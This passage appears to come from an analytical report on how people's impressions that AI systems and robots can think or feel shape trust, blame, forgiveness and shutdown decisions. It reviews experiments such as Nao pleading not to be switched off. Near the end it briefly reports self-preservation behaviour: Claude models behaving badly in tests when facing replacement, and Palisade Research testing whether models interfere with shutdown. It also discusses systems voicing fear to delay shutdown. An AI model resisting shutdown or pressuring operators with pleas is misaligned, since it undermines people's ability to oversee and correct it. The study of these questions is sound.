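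The reason stated trust behaved differently is less clear. Some people give high ratings to everything, which would make questionnaire answers correlate more strongly with each other than with behaviour. Participants may also have taken "trust in general" to include advice on matters such as a quarrel with a friend, where a conscious adviser might seem more helpful than on a factual question such as the population of Colombia. Either way, a company that surveys its operators' trust in a system could misjudge how much they rely on it. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier evidence that human-likeness affects people's stated trust more than their behaviour, which depends more on the accuracy of the advice.

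### Better advice did not get more followers

In this experiment, however, behaviour didn't depend much on accuracy either. The advice came from earlier participants' answers, so it was correct 62.48% of the time. People who received more accurate advice were not significantly more likely to follow it (*r* = 0.06). People also didn't become warier as wrong answers accumulated. They took the advice in 57% of disagreements during the first 20 questions and 60% during the last 20.

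This looks like poor calibration, but participants had little chance to do better because they never found out which country was larger. The only feedback they got was on whether they had correctly remembered ChatGPT's previous answer, as a test of attention. They could therefore judge the advice only against their own knowledge, which was no better than the adviser's.

Following the advice was also about as accurate as ignoring it. Participants got 62.70% of questions right on their own, nearly the same as the adviser. Each question had two possible answers, so when a participant and the adviser disagreed, one of them had to be right. Because their overall accuracy was nearly equal, each was right in about half of these disagreements. Switching to the adviser's answer therefore helped about as often as it hurt, and participants' final accuracy was almost unchanged at 63.08%.

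People who took less advice because ChatGPT seemed to have feelings did not get fewer answers right in this study, but they would have if the advice had been better. If the adviser is right in 80 of every 100 disagreements, and people can't tell which 80, someone who switches 58 times gets about 55 answers right, while someone who switches 49 times gets about 49. The estimate above implies roughly this gap of nine switches for a 20-point difference in perceived experience. If the adviser is right in only 20 of every 100 disagreements, the person who switches less gets more answers right, by the same margin. A current chatbot would do far better than 62% on questions like these, so in practice distrust would probably have led to fewer correct answers.

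### Who sees feelings in ChatGPT

The experiment's main weakness is that it did not manipulate how much of a mind participants perceived in ChatGPT. People who see feelings in ChatGPT may differ from others in ways that also affect how they take advice. For example, Colombatto and colleagues found that participants who often used social AI, such as the companion app Replika, thought ChatGPT more conscious and took less of its advice. Advice-taking fell by about 2.3 percentage points with each step up an eight-step scale of how often people used social AI. Perhaps these users see chatbots as company and don't expect them to know facts. If so, they might have ignored the advice even if they had seen no feelings in ChatGPT.

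The quiz itself probably didn't produce the link. People rated intelligence and experience about the same whether they did so before or after it.

Experience ratings were also very low, averaging 12.25 out of 100, so the estimated effect depends heavily on the minority of participants who attributed more than minimal feeling to the AI. The *p*-value of 0.042 is barely significant, although the researchers' Bayesian analysis gave stronger support. The task was a quiz about populations, and mistakes carried no penalty. An operator who could lose a job over a wrong decision might think less about the AI's supposed feelings, or worry about them more.

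### Generosity and trust towards bots

*Perception of Experience Influences Altruism and Perception of Agency Influences Trust* (Oudah, Makovi and colleagues, 2024) paired 150 participants with bots in an experiment with money. Participants read one sentence describing the robot as either capable or not capable of "feeling pain", and another describing it as either capable or not capable of "planning actions and exercising self-control". Because the researchers chose these descriptions, the experiment avoids the problem that people who see feelings in a machine may differ from those who don't.

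Participants played two single-round games. In a dictator game, one player decides how much money to share and the other has no say, so the amount shared measures altruism. In the usual version of a trust game, the money a player sends grows in value, and the recipient decides how much to send back. A player who sends a lot is therefore trusting the recipient to be fair.

In a study by Oudah and colleagues, participants gave more in the dictator game to bots that could feel pain, whether or not the bots could plan. In the trust game, they sent more to bots that could plan and control themselves, whether or not the bots could feel pain. The study was published as a one-page abstract that shows the amounts only in a chart, and its text gives no effect sizes or statistical tests, so the effects could be large or barely detectable.

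The results agree with the quiz on agency but not quite on experience. The ability to feel pain seems to have made no difference to trust in the game, whereas perceived experience was associated with less advice-taking in the quiz. Chance could explain this difference, since 150 people are too few to reveal a small effect. The two studies also measured different kinds of trust, because a quiz adviser needs to know the answer, while a partner in a trust game needs to resist keeping the money. The phrase "exercising self-control" may therefore have eased people's worry that the partner would keep it.

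The dictator game result is more worrying for the insurance company, because a claims handler might be kinder to a system that seems anxious without thinking it is any more accurate.

### Competence and goodwill

Psychologists often divide trustworthiness into ability (competence), integrity (honesty) and benevolence (concern for the other person's interests). In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 270 American Reddit users to judge an AI assistant on all three. The assistant appeared beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. For some participants it only summarised the post, and for others it also tagged the topic and checked facts.

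People who rated the assistant as more intelligent had more trust in its benevolence (standardised coefficient 0.36), its integrity (0.49) and especially its ability (0.65). Participants also rated how much the assistant felt like a person with its own personality. Among people who thought it equally intelligent, those who found it more like a person thought it more benevolent (0.34), but not significantly more honest (0.07) or able (0.02).

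The link between intelligence and ability isn't surprising, because Mao and colleagues measured intelligence with the Godspeed questionnaire, whose items include "competent", so people were answering almost the same question twice. The finding about benevolence is more informative, because it suggests that when people trust a human-like machine more, they may be trusting its intentions rather than its answers. This could explain why people who saw ChatGPT as more conscious trusted it more in general but weren't more likely to take its advice about populations.

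These are still correlations between answers to one survey, and most people didn't see the assistant as much like a person, rating it 2.61 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. Being like a person also involves more than having feelings. Mao and colleagues did manipulate the number of functions the assistant had. Having three functions instead of one made it seem more versatile, but not reliably more intelligent or trustworthy once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

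### Personal and emotional advice

Benevolence should matter more when someone asks for advice about a divorce than when they ask a factual question about Colombia. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the capacity for emotion may matter more than intelligence for advice on relationships or mental health. If so, the effect of perceived experience might reverse, so that people who think an AI can feel follow its advice more.

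Direct evidence for this is lacking, though some related work hints at it. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who used AI such as ChatGPT for emotional support at least once a week. The participants kept diaries for two weeks, gave interviews and could share their chats. All 24 mentioned convenience as a reason for relying on AI. Their trust grew as personalised replies made the AI familiar, and it also depended on how well they understood the technology and how much they felt in control of the conversation. None of these factors requires a belief that the AI has feelings.

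The AI's warm, personal language seemed to encourage some of this trust, but it also made people less likely to remember they were talking to a machine. The study had only 24 participants, all frequent users, and no comparison group, so it can't show how much either effect matters or whether people who see no feelings in AI avoid it.

Volpato and colleagues also cite a study of AI support for social anxiety, in which people with more severe problems came to trust the AI because it seemed empathetic and non-judgemental. Among people with milder symptoms, weaknesses such as inaccuracy and poor memory limited trust. However, an AI can seem empathetic by responding well to someone's distress without seeming to feel distress itself. In Jang and colleagues' experiment with the AI counsellor Cure, students felt less close to a robotic-looking counsellor when it presented a painful experience as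 its own than when it told someone else's story. Apparent feeling may therefore not always help, even in an emotional conversation.

A better test would combine the methods of the quiz and the money games. Researchers could tell a random half of participants that an adviser can feel, then offer everyone the same advice about populations and about a quarrel with a friend. The result would matter more to operators such as a crisis helpline supervisor who approves an AI's replies before callers see them than to a claims handler.

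### Displayed reasoning

Many AI systems now show users a version of their reasoning, often as a series of steps. It resembles a person thinking aloud, so it could affect perceived agency more than perceived experience. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that it can lead people to hand over their judgement to a machine. Their argument is roughly as follows:

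1. A system displays text such as "First, I identify the relevant variables", which looks like human reasoning.
2. The user starts to describe the system as thinking, and so sees it as something that could make a judgement.
3. The user also believes that the system has better knowledge or expertise than they do.
4. The user accepts its conclusion instead of weighing the evidence.

Lack and colleagues call anthropomorphism a "vehicle" for deference rather than its "driver", because the second step isn't enough without the third. They point out that all humans can think, but most people wouldn't ask just anyone to calculate a dose of medicine. The quiz results fit this well, since people took more advice from ChatGPT if they thought it was intelligent, while thinking it was conscious made little difference.

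Lack and colleagues make a conceptual argument and report no experiment of their own. They cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check a source, but many of them may not care enough about the answer to check. They also cite a more relevant study, in which adding an explanation increased trust even when its content was random.

Mao and colleagues' experiment partly tests this, and its results don't support the idea that any explanation is enough to produce the effect that Lack and colleagues fear. A randomly chosen half of the participants saw a panel headed "Why this analysis", which gave a brief reason for the assistant's output. About three quarters of them noticed it. The panel had almost no effect on how intelligent or able the assistant seemed. There was a hint that it made the assistant seem more benevolent, but this disappeared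 after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Longer displays might still have the feared effect, because a page of reasoning in which the system expresses doubt and corrects itself is much more like human thought than one short panel.

Lack and colleagues recommend that people stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs, because the reasons may not match how the model reached its answer. This recommendation seems too strong for operators. A claims handler who reads that a system refused a claim because the policy expired in March can look up the policy. The reason is useful even if it doesn't reflect how the system reached its decision, as long as the handler checks the date and isn't just impressed that the system gave a reason.

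### Trust after mistakes

People may be less forgiving of bad advice from a machine than from a person. The news report *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016) describes an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which participants made scheduling forecasts for a hospital with the help of an adviser. After receiving bad advice, they were less likely to return to an automated adviser than to a human one.

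If people judge machines more harshly because machines aren't human, a human-like design should protect trust. De Visser, Monfort and colleagues tested this in *Almost Human* (2016), using three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave advice that became less and less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers fell less as their advice got worse, which de Visser and colleagues call trust resilience.

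A later study, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, did not find the same effect. Its 60 participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The advisers' accuracy fell in stages from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%. Trust declined differently for different advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Because the study used a different task and a small sample, it doesn't refute the original finding, but it does make relying on that finding unwise.

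Trust resilience is usually good after a single mistake by a reliable system, because abandoning the system would do more harm than the mistake did. When the advice has become worthless, continued trust is overtrust. If an adviser is always wrong on a question with two answers, someone who notices can still benefit by doing the opposite. Designers who make a system more human-like to prevent unfair distrust may also keep operators from distrusting it when they should.

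Neither study separates perceived agency from perceived experience. An avatar's face and manner may make it seem both cleverer and more able to feel than a plain computer. Research on service robots is more helpful here because it measured the two separately.

### Forgiveness for robots that seem to feel

In *Robots at Work*, Yam, Bigman and colleagues (2021) studied guests at the world's first robot-staffed hotel. They expected guests to forgive mistakes more easily if the robots seemed able to feel, and less easily if the robots seemed able to think, because a thinking robot should know better.

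The results supported only the first prediction. Mistakes reduced guests' satisfaction less when guests perceived more experience in the robots, while perceived agency made no reliable difference. Yam and colleagues found the same pattern in a laboratory experiment with a service robot. Guests were also generally more satisfied with robots that seemed more human, and perceived experience, not agency, helped explain this.

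The hotel study has the advantage that real customers met real robots, but its findings about perceived minds are correlations. Guests who were enjoying their stay might have been more inclined both to see feelings in the robots and to overlook mistakes. Satisfaction is also different from forgiveness, since a guest can like a clumsy robot and still not trust it with luggage.

The kind of mistake seems to matter as well. In research described by Singapore Management University, customers reacted differently to failures by humanoid and non-humanoid robots in some cases, but not when the robot failed at its basic task, such as delivering an order to the right place. People tend to see such failures as a lack of competence rather than warmth. Humanoid robots could also win back customers with a sincere apology, but apologies from non-humanoid robots did little good.

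Most mistakes that worry operators are failures at the basic task, such as a claims system refusing a valid claim, and politeness doesn't make up for them. So the forgiveness hotel guests showed may not extend to people who check a system's decisions, though nobody has tested this with operators. If it does, an anxious-sounding apology after each error could make the errors seem less serious than they are.

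### Blame for machines that seem to plan

In theory, perceived agency should increase blame, because people usually blame someone more for harm that was intended or foreseen. In the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues, respondents thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death. The evidence on machines is more complicated.

In the driving simulator, people blamed the car more for a crash when it drove itself than when they drove it. But they blamed a self-driving car named Iris less than an unnamed one, although Iris seemed to have more of a mind. Another driver clearly caused the crash, and Waytz and colleagues argue that people more readily believe a driver wasn't at fault if they consider that driver competent. The researchers expected Iris to get more credit if it had avoided the crash, but they didn't test this. They also didn't test a crash caused by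 the car itself, which is the case that matters most after an AI error.

In *When your boss is a robot* (Yam, Goh and colleagues, 2022), a robot supervisor criticised people harshly. In the first of two experiments, 179 students at an Asian university took a football quiz and played a passing game. The robot told them that they had done very badly, whatever their real performance. For half the students, the robot was called Paul and had an animated face and an American accent. For the others, it was called "Robot 17,541" and had a blank screen and a mechanical voice. Afterwards, students could turn a knob that supposedly drew power away from the robot, slowing its thinking and, at the highest setting, putting it into something "like a coma".

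Students saw more agency in Paul (5.41 against 4.92 on a 1-to-7 scale). Those who saw more agency in the robot felt more abused by its criticism (*r* = 0.29), and those who felt more abused turned the knob further (*r* = 0.34). They had rated the robot's agency before it criticised them, so the criticism can't have caused those ratings. In a second experiment, 164 students watched the robot criticise someone else, and the links were similar.

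Perceived experience, by contrast, had no clear connection with either reaction. Students who thought that the robot could feel pain and fear turned the knob about as far as the others did. The correlation between perceived experience and how far students turned the knob was 0.09 in the first experiment and −0.08 in the second, compared with 0.19 and 0.28 for perceived agency.

Students turned the knob about as far for Paul as for Robot 17,541 and felt about equally abused by both, so these results don't support the claim in the paper's subtitle that human-like robots provoke more retaliation. The estimated effect through perceived agency and perceived abuse was only 0.08 points on the seven-point knob. Either something else about Paul, such as a friendlier face, offset the effect of his greater perceived agency, or perceived agency and the feeling of abuse go together for some other reason.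 For example, students who take robots seriously may both see more agency in them and mind their insults more.

Perceived experience therefore seems to explain forgiveness better, and perceived agency seems to explain blame better, but only in particular roles. Perceived agency didn't make hotel guests less forgiving, and perceived experience didn't protect a rude supervisor. According to an article on this research from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people see robots as "friends" when the robots serve them and as threats when they can criticise or replace them. A claims system could seem like both, because it saves the handler work but may one day take over the job. A handler who has been told that the system plans several steps ahead may also find its mistakes harder to excuse.

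## Switching off, commanding and risking machines that seem to feel

Switching a machine off, forcing it to obey or sending it into danger might seem to harm it, at least to someone who thinks it can feel, whereas ignoring its advice does nothing to it. If perceived experience affects any of an operator's decisions, it should affect whether they switch off, command or risk the machine.

### From a plea to a decision

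Suppose a claims handler at the insurance company is about to switch off its anxious-sounding system when the screen shows "Please don't, I'm frightened." The handler may believe the system is afraid, and may then feel sympathy or judge that its fear matters morally, much as a description of feelings led readers to give Corion more moral consideration. As a result, the handler may hesitate or leave the system running. But the handler might not believe the system is afraid, might believe it but not care, or might care and still switch it off.

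The message could also delay the handler for reasons that have little to do with feeling. It is a request, and people often comply with requests out of politeness. It is also unexpected, so the handler may stop to work out whether something has gone wrong. People in a laboratory may also pause because they suspect that the experimenter is testing their kindness or obedience. Since the delay could look the same in every case, researchers can separate these explanations only by varying each factor, for example with a machine that seems distressed but asks for nothing.

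### A robot that asked to stay on

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on this question. Its 85 participants, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The researchers told participants that the sessions were testing a new algorithm, but an experimenter in another room was choosing Nao's replies from a script.

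Some participants had a social conversation, in which Nao joked and talked about itself, claiming to have once eaten a pizza as big as it was. The others had a functional one, in which Nao only recorded their answers. A voice from a loudspeaker then told each participant that the data would take some time to save, and that they could switch Nao off if they wanted to. In about half the sessions, Nao objected: "No! Please do not switch me off!" It added that it was scared of staying in the dark.

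Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 (30%) left Nao on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no objection. Chance would very rarely produce such a large difference (*p* < 0.001). The style of the earlier conversation had no significant effect on the decision.

The plea changed what people did, though most still switched Nao off. But the loudspeaker announcement only permitted them to switch it off and didn't order them to. When Horstmann and colleagues asked whether the announcement had felt like a request (1) or a free choice (5), the average answer was 2.92, close to the middle. An operator whose manager has ordered a shutdown has less room to refuse, so 30% is a poor forecast of how many operators would refuse at work.

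The 14 people who left Nao on gave their reasons, some more than one. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice. Two were curious whether it would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

Sympathy was the most common reason participants gave, as expected if apparent feeling makes people hesitate. But respecting a robot's will has more to do with its agency than with its experience. Nao expressed a wish and a fear together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Horstmann and colleagues treat the objection as a sign of autonomy, and they didn't ask participants how far they thought Nao could feel. People's explanations of their own behaviour can also be unreliable. For example, some participants may have cited compassion because it is more flattering than admitting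 they didn't know how the button worked.

Most participants seem to have taken the decision calmly. On average, they rated it fairly easy, at 75 on a scale from 1 to 101, and rated their tension and worry afterwards at 1.74 on a scale from 1 to 4. Horstmann and colleagues don't report average stress for each version of the experiment, so we can't tell whether hearing the objection was stressful in itself.

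Participants liked Nao better after the social conversation, and those who liked it better felt more stress. The conversation's estimated effect on stress through liking was small, about 0.08 points. It is also uncertain whether the liking came before the stress, because participants rated how likeable Nao was after deciding whether to switch it off. Someone who felt bad about switching it off may have rated it more kindly as a result.

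### The longest hesitation

Horstmann and colleagues also timed how long people waited before first trying to switch Nao off. They measured from the end of the announcement or the objection, and left out everyone who kept Nao on.

| Earlier conversation | Nao's reaction | Average hesitation (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Silent | 5.05 | 2.18 |
| Social | Objected | 6.19 | 4.61 |
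| Functional | Silent | 4.28 | 2.49 |
| Functional | Objected | 14.36 | 15.39 |

The objection added about ten seconds of hesitation after a functional conversation but only about one second after a social one, although the researchers had expected people to hesitate longest over the friendly robot. They suggest that people who had heard Nao chat about pizza and birthdays had already made some sense of a robot that talks about itself, while those who had heard only "Your answer has been recorded" suddenly had to reconcile a machine-like robot with an emotional outburst.

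This resembles the conflict between expectation and apparent feeling that Gray and Wegner used to explain unease. It also suggests that surprise caused most of the long delay. If sympathy had caused it, people should have hesitated longer over the robot they liked better, but Horstmann and colleagues did not find that the conversation significantly affected hesitation by changing how much people liked the robot. Some participants may have wondered whether the robot was malfunctioning.

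The average of 14.36 seconds is also less reliable than it looks. The published averages imply that it comes from only 14 people, and the large standard deviation suggests that a few very long pauses raised it a lot. If one of the 14 had waited 60 seconds instead of 10, the average would have risen by about 3.6 seconds. The timings also leave out everyone who left the robot on, who were the people the plea affected most. Whether someone switches a machine off is therefore better evidence of sympathy than how long they take.

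People with very negative attitudes towards robots took about the same time to switch Nao off whatever it said. Technology enthusiasts hesitated longer after the functional conversation than after the social one, and Horstmann and colleagues suggest they were curious about what Nao would do next. There was weaker evidence that the robot's objection delayed enthusiasts more than other people (*p* = 0.077). In the Ellix experiments, people who enjoyed technology found a robot with a mind less eerie than others did. An insurance company that hires technical enthusiasts might therefore get handlers who are less uneasy about a pleading system but no quicker to shut it down.

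### A robot that everyone switched off

In an earlier experiment, every participant switched a robot off, although it begged them not to. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a robot with an expressive face (*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*). iCat gave some participants clever suggestions and others poor ones. It was also either agreeable, asking politely whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting it was its turn. Afterwards, the experimenter told participants over a walkie-talkie to switch the robot off.

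The written instructions warned participants that switching iCat off would erase its memory and personality forever. To do it, they had to turn a dial, and the robot's speech slowed as the dial moved towards "off". Nobody forced them to switch it off, yet all 38 people in the analysis did.

| iCat's suggestions | iCat's manner | Participants | Average time to switch it off (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
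| Clever | Agreeable | 8 | 34.5 |
| Clever | Disagreeable | 8 | 15.3 |
| Poor | Agreeable | 11 | 17.7 |
| Poor | Disagreeable | 11 | 11.8 |

These times are not comparable with those for Nao because Bartneck and colleagues started timing at the experimenter's instruction, so their figures include the time people spent listening to iCat beg. Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average. People may have taken longer to switch off the agreeable robot partly because it was polite and they let it finish speaking.

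Bartneck and colleagues conclude that an intelligent robot seems more alive, but they used hesitation to measure how alive it seemed, so the experiment can't also show that seeming alive caused the hesitation. They also mention reciprocity, since people may be reluctant to switch off a partner that has just helped them. Helpful suggestions are a sign of competence and perhaps agency, so the result suggests that a machine's abilities can delay a shutdown even when it doesn't claim to feel any more. Even this is uncertain, because each group was small and the *p*-value for the effect of intelligence was 0.048. The researchers ask readers to treat the results "with great care".

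iCat begged in every version, so the experiment can't show whether begging makes a difference. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard Nao's plea left it on, but nobody left iCat on. This is probably because iCat's players had been told before the game to switch it off, while Nao's partners unexpectedly had a choice. Differences in the robots, pleas and participants may also have contributed.

Other research also suggests that people obey instructions to hurt a robot even when they feel sorry for it. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Bartneck and three others that repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot receiving the electric shocks. When the experimenter urged them on, every participant went up to the highest voltage, compared with 40% in the corresponding study with a human actor. Yet the participants showed compassion for the robot and seemed uncomfortable.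 An operator's sympathy may therefore show in their face or delay them by a few seconds without changing what they do.

### Protests and pitiful noises

Operators sometimes also have to insist on a command. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University had participants tell a robot to knock down a tower of cans it had just built. The robot protested and acted increasingly distressed. More people left the tower standing when the robot protested than when it simply obeyed.

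Unlike Nao's plea, this protest had a justification, because the robot had built the tower itself. A person might give way because the reason is good and not because the robot seems upset. Similarly, if the insurance company's claims system responds to a shutdown command by warning that 40 decisions are unsaved, a sensible handler will wait, whether or not the system seems able to feel.

The robot's body doesn't seem to explain why people gave way. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) compared a small humanoid robot with a non-humanoid one and found no significant difference in how people behaved. People rated the two robots' agency about the same. These initial results could easily have missed a modest difference. But both robots spoke aloud, so the voice might have mattered more than the words. *When Robots Object* (Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz) tested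 this and found evidence that a protest in words can work without being spoken. That matters for chatbots and claims software, which usually have only a screen.

To separate the effect of distress from that of a request, researchers need a machine that shows distress without asking for anything. Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University in the Netherlands came close to this by letting people choose between shaking a robot and doing a boring task. According to International Business Times' *People Will Feel Sorry For Robots That Make Pitiful Noises, Researcher Finds*, most had no problem shaking a silent robot but chose the boring task once it made pitiful sounds. The robot made no spoken request, so obedience to one can't explain their choice.

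Participants might still have disliked the noise itself, as people dislike a car alarm, or guessed what Wieringa was looking for. Wieringa reports in Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot if it can pretend to be distressed, which makes dislike of the noise less likely to be the full explanation. Wieringa also warns that companies could exploit this guilt for profit.

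A story about a machine can affect how people treat it even if the machine does nothing. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* cites an experiment in which people were more hesitant to hit a bug-shaped robot with a hammer after reading about its personal preferences and experiences than after reading no story. An operator who has read a vendor's brochure about an "anxious" system could respond similarly before the system has said anything about its feelings.

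The same paper concerns the harm-made mind effect, in which people attribute more capacity for pain to a robot because someone has harmed it. If people say a robot could suffer after they have switched it off, switching it off may have produced that belief. Researchers who want to know whether perceived feeling causes hesitation therefore need to measure that perception before participants decide what to do to the machine.

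### Sacrificing a robot to save people

Unlike these experiments, a study by Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and their colleagues compared feeling with agency directly. It used hypothetical dilemmas in which people decided whether to put one individual at risk to save a group of injured humans. The individual was a human, a humanoid robot or an obviously mechanical robot, according to LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019). Some participants first read a neutral story about the robot, and others read one that presented it as compassionate or as having perceptions, experiences and thoughts of its own.

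People were more willing overall to sacrifice robots than humans, according to the blog post *Caring About Robots* (2019). They were less willing to sacrifice a robot if it looked human or if the story had humanised it. LMU says that many participants would have sacrificed the injured people to spare a robot with feelings. The title of its press release makes this sound like the usual choice, despite the overall result.

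The humanising stories mixed feelings with thoughts, so Nijssen and colleagues ran a second study in which some stories showed the robot acting on its own initiative and others showed it having feelings. *Caring About Robots* reports that feelings had the larger effect on whether people treated the robot like a person. It gives no figures, so agency may have had a smaller effect or almost none. The result resembles Oudah and colleagues' finding that people shared more money with bots that could feel pain, whether or not the bots could plan.

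This is the clearest evidence that experience protects a machine more than agency does. But the participants risked nothing by saying they would spare a robot, and nobody could get hurt. *One size fits all?* describes a later study in which Nijssen and colleagues tried a more ordinary kind of decision. A person picks an item from a small set, and the considerate choice is to leave the one that has no duplicate. If there are two blue pens and one black one, for example, taking a blue pen leaves the next person a choice of colour.

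Making a robot seem more human did not make people more considerate towards it in this task. People may think about a robot's feelings when a dramatic dilemma draws attention to them, but forget them when choosing a pen. An operator's routine decisions, such as restarting a system overnight, are probably more like choosing a pen, though a direct plea from the system might make a restart feel more like the dilemma.

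Apparent feeling doesn't always protect a machine, either. It didn't protect the rude robot supervisor in Yam and colleagues' experiments. People may need to like a machine, or at least not resent it, before its apparent feelings lead them to treat it better.

### Soldiers and their robots

Bomb-disposal technicians use robots to inspect and sometimes disarm explosives so that a person doesn't have to go near them. Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 of these technicians, from every branch of the US military, for the doctoral thesis *The Quiet Professional* (Carpenter, 2013).

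The technicians all called their robots tools, but many also treated them as more than that. Armstrong's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield* reports that many named their robots, often after celebrities, wives or girlfriends, and some painted the name on the side. When an explosion destroyed a robot, their first reaction was anger at losing expensive equipment. Some also felt loss, calling the robot a "poor little guy" or saying they had held a funeral. University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says* reports that they were clear about what the robots were for but struggled with how to interact with them.

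They nevertheless told Carpenter that the chance of losing a robot did not affect their decision to send it into danger. This is the best available evidence from real operators, and it suggests that people can grow attached to a machine and still use it as intended. But it is self-reported, and soldiers may not want to admit that they hesitated over a robot, or may not have noticed. Mission records could show whether crews with named robots sent them out later or less often, but the study relied on interviews.

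The decision to send the robot is also easier than most because, if it stays behind, a colleague may have to walk up to the bomb. Sympathy for the robot then competes with concern for a friend. The claims handler faces no such choice, and may find it easier to indulge a machine when the result is a few late payments.

The technicians' attachment may have had little to do with perceived feeling. These robots didn't look like people or animals, and nothing in the accounts suggests they expressed fear. Some operators saw the robot as an extension of themselves and felt its failures reflected badly on them. They might mourn it as a musician mourns a broken violin. Armstrong reports that Carpenter worries more about future robots that resemble humans or animals, because soldiers might hesitate to use them.

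In one well-known story, an Army colonel did let sympathy affect a decision. Joel Garreau told it in The Washington Post in 2007, and Stereophile's *Bonding With the Machine* reprints the passage. The robot builder Mark Tilden was watching one of his robots clear a minefield in a test. Each time it blew up a mine, it lost a leg, picked itself up and carried on with those it had left. When it was dragging itself along on one leg, the colonel in charge ordered the test stopped because he found it "inhumane".

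The passage does not name the colonel or date the test, and no official record of the test seems to be public. This newspaper anecdote can show that such a reaction is plausible, but not how often it happens. It also does not show that the colonel believed the robot could suffer, because a badly damaged thing that keeps crawling can be hard to watch even for someone who is certain that it feels nothing.

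The Independent quotes Tilden as saying that a minesweeping robot mustn't look cute, because its users would grow fond of it and keep it out of the minefield. If the story about the colonel is accurate, looking like an insect didn't prevent such sympathy, because the colonel reacted to how the robot moved. Sympathy led the colonel to have a machine stopped but led Nao's partners to leave one running, so a company can't assume that operators who feel sorry for a system will always err in the same direction.

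### Retiring GPT-4o and Claude

Millions of people talk to language models every day, and companies regularly retire old ones. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model with a warm conversational style, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though that could be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users.

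Users' attachment to GPT-4o clearly affected its shutdown, but OpenAI made the decision, so this isn't a case of attachment making an operator hesitate to switch off a machine. A company may restore a model out of pity for it, concern for distressed customers or fear of losing their subscriptions. OpenAI said that some users needed more time to adapt their work and that they liked GPT-4o's style and warmth. Neither reason depends on GPT-4o having feelings, and a person can miss a chatbot's tone as they would miss a discontinued magazine.

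Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given a different reason for caution. In November 2025, it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences about future models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences.

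The company gave several reasons. Some users value particular models, researchers may want to study old ones, and Claude models had behaved badly in some tests when they faced replacement. The most speculative reason was that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic applied the policy to Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers.

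This last reason is about moral consideration under uncertainty and doesn't require sympathy. Someone can think it unlikely that a model feels anything, have no affection for it and still decide that keeping a copy is a cheap precaution. By contrast, the claims handler who can't bring themselves to press the button may be guided by a strong feeling, without any considered view about whether the system can suffer.

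Preserving a retired model's weights also means that someone could run it again. Bartneck and colleagues' participants, by contrast, believed that they were erasing iCat's personality forever. Operators might find it easier to switch off a system if they know that its weights are safe. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a company could easily tell its operators what a shutdown does and doesn't destroy.

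### The missing experiment with language models

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether a person will switch off a language model that says it is afraid. Much of the recent research on shutdown has examined the models themselves. In 2025, for example, Palisade Research tested whether models would interfere with a mechanism for shutting them down. Colombatto and Fleming, among others, have surveyed people about whether they think ChatGPT has experiences, but not about what they would do to it.

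The evidence on robots doesn't necessarily apply to chatbots. A chatbot has no face to watch and no body that goes limp when it is switched off. It may be running thousands of conversations at once, so closing one hardly resembles killing it. But it can argue far better than Nao, which had only a few scripted sentences, and it can refer to things the operator has said over months of work.

Researchers could run such an experiment by hiring experienced claims handlers to work with a system for a week and then telling them to shut it down before a deadline. A random quarter of the handlers would see only the usual confirmation message. The others would each see a plain request to stay on, an expression of fear with no request, or a practical reason to wait. If handlers delayed only after the request, politeness would be a better explanation than sympathy. If they delayed after the expression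 of fear, and delayed more when they had earlier rated the system as able to feel, the case for sympathy would be much stronger.

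## How these reactions enter an oversight decision

A claims handler who hesitates over a frightened-sounding message may be making a mistake or may have noticed something that matters. To tell which, we need a standard for a good decision and a description of how an impression of a mind can lead the handler to depart from that standard.

### What counts as a distortion

Attributing a mind to a system distorts an oversight decision if it changes the decision without tracking the system's reliability, its danger or any real interests it has. If a handler checks one system more closely because it chooses its own cases, and such systems do more damage when they fail, the impression of autonomy has improved the decision. A message such as "I'm worried about this refusal" can also help if the system mostly produces it when it is about to be wrong. But if a handler lets a doubtful refusal stand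 because correcting a system that seems anxious feels unkind, the attribution has distorted the decision, unless the correction really harms the system.

A company can use its records of errors and losses to check how reliable or dangerous a system is, but no record shows whether the system has interests. It is therefore harder to judge whether sympathy for the system is misplaced than whether confidence or fear is.

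### A threshold for intervening

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A handler looks at one output, such as a refused claim, and either lets it pass or intervenes. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance that the output is harmful.
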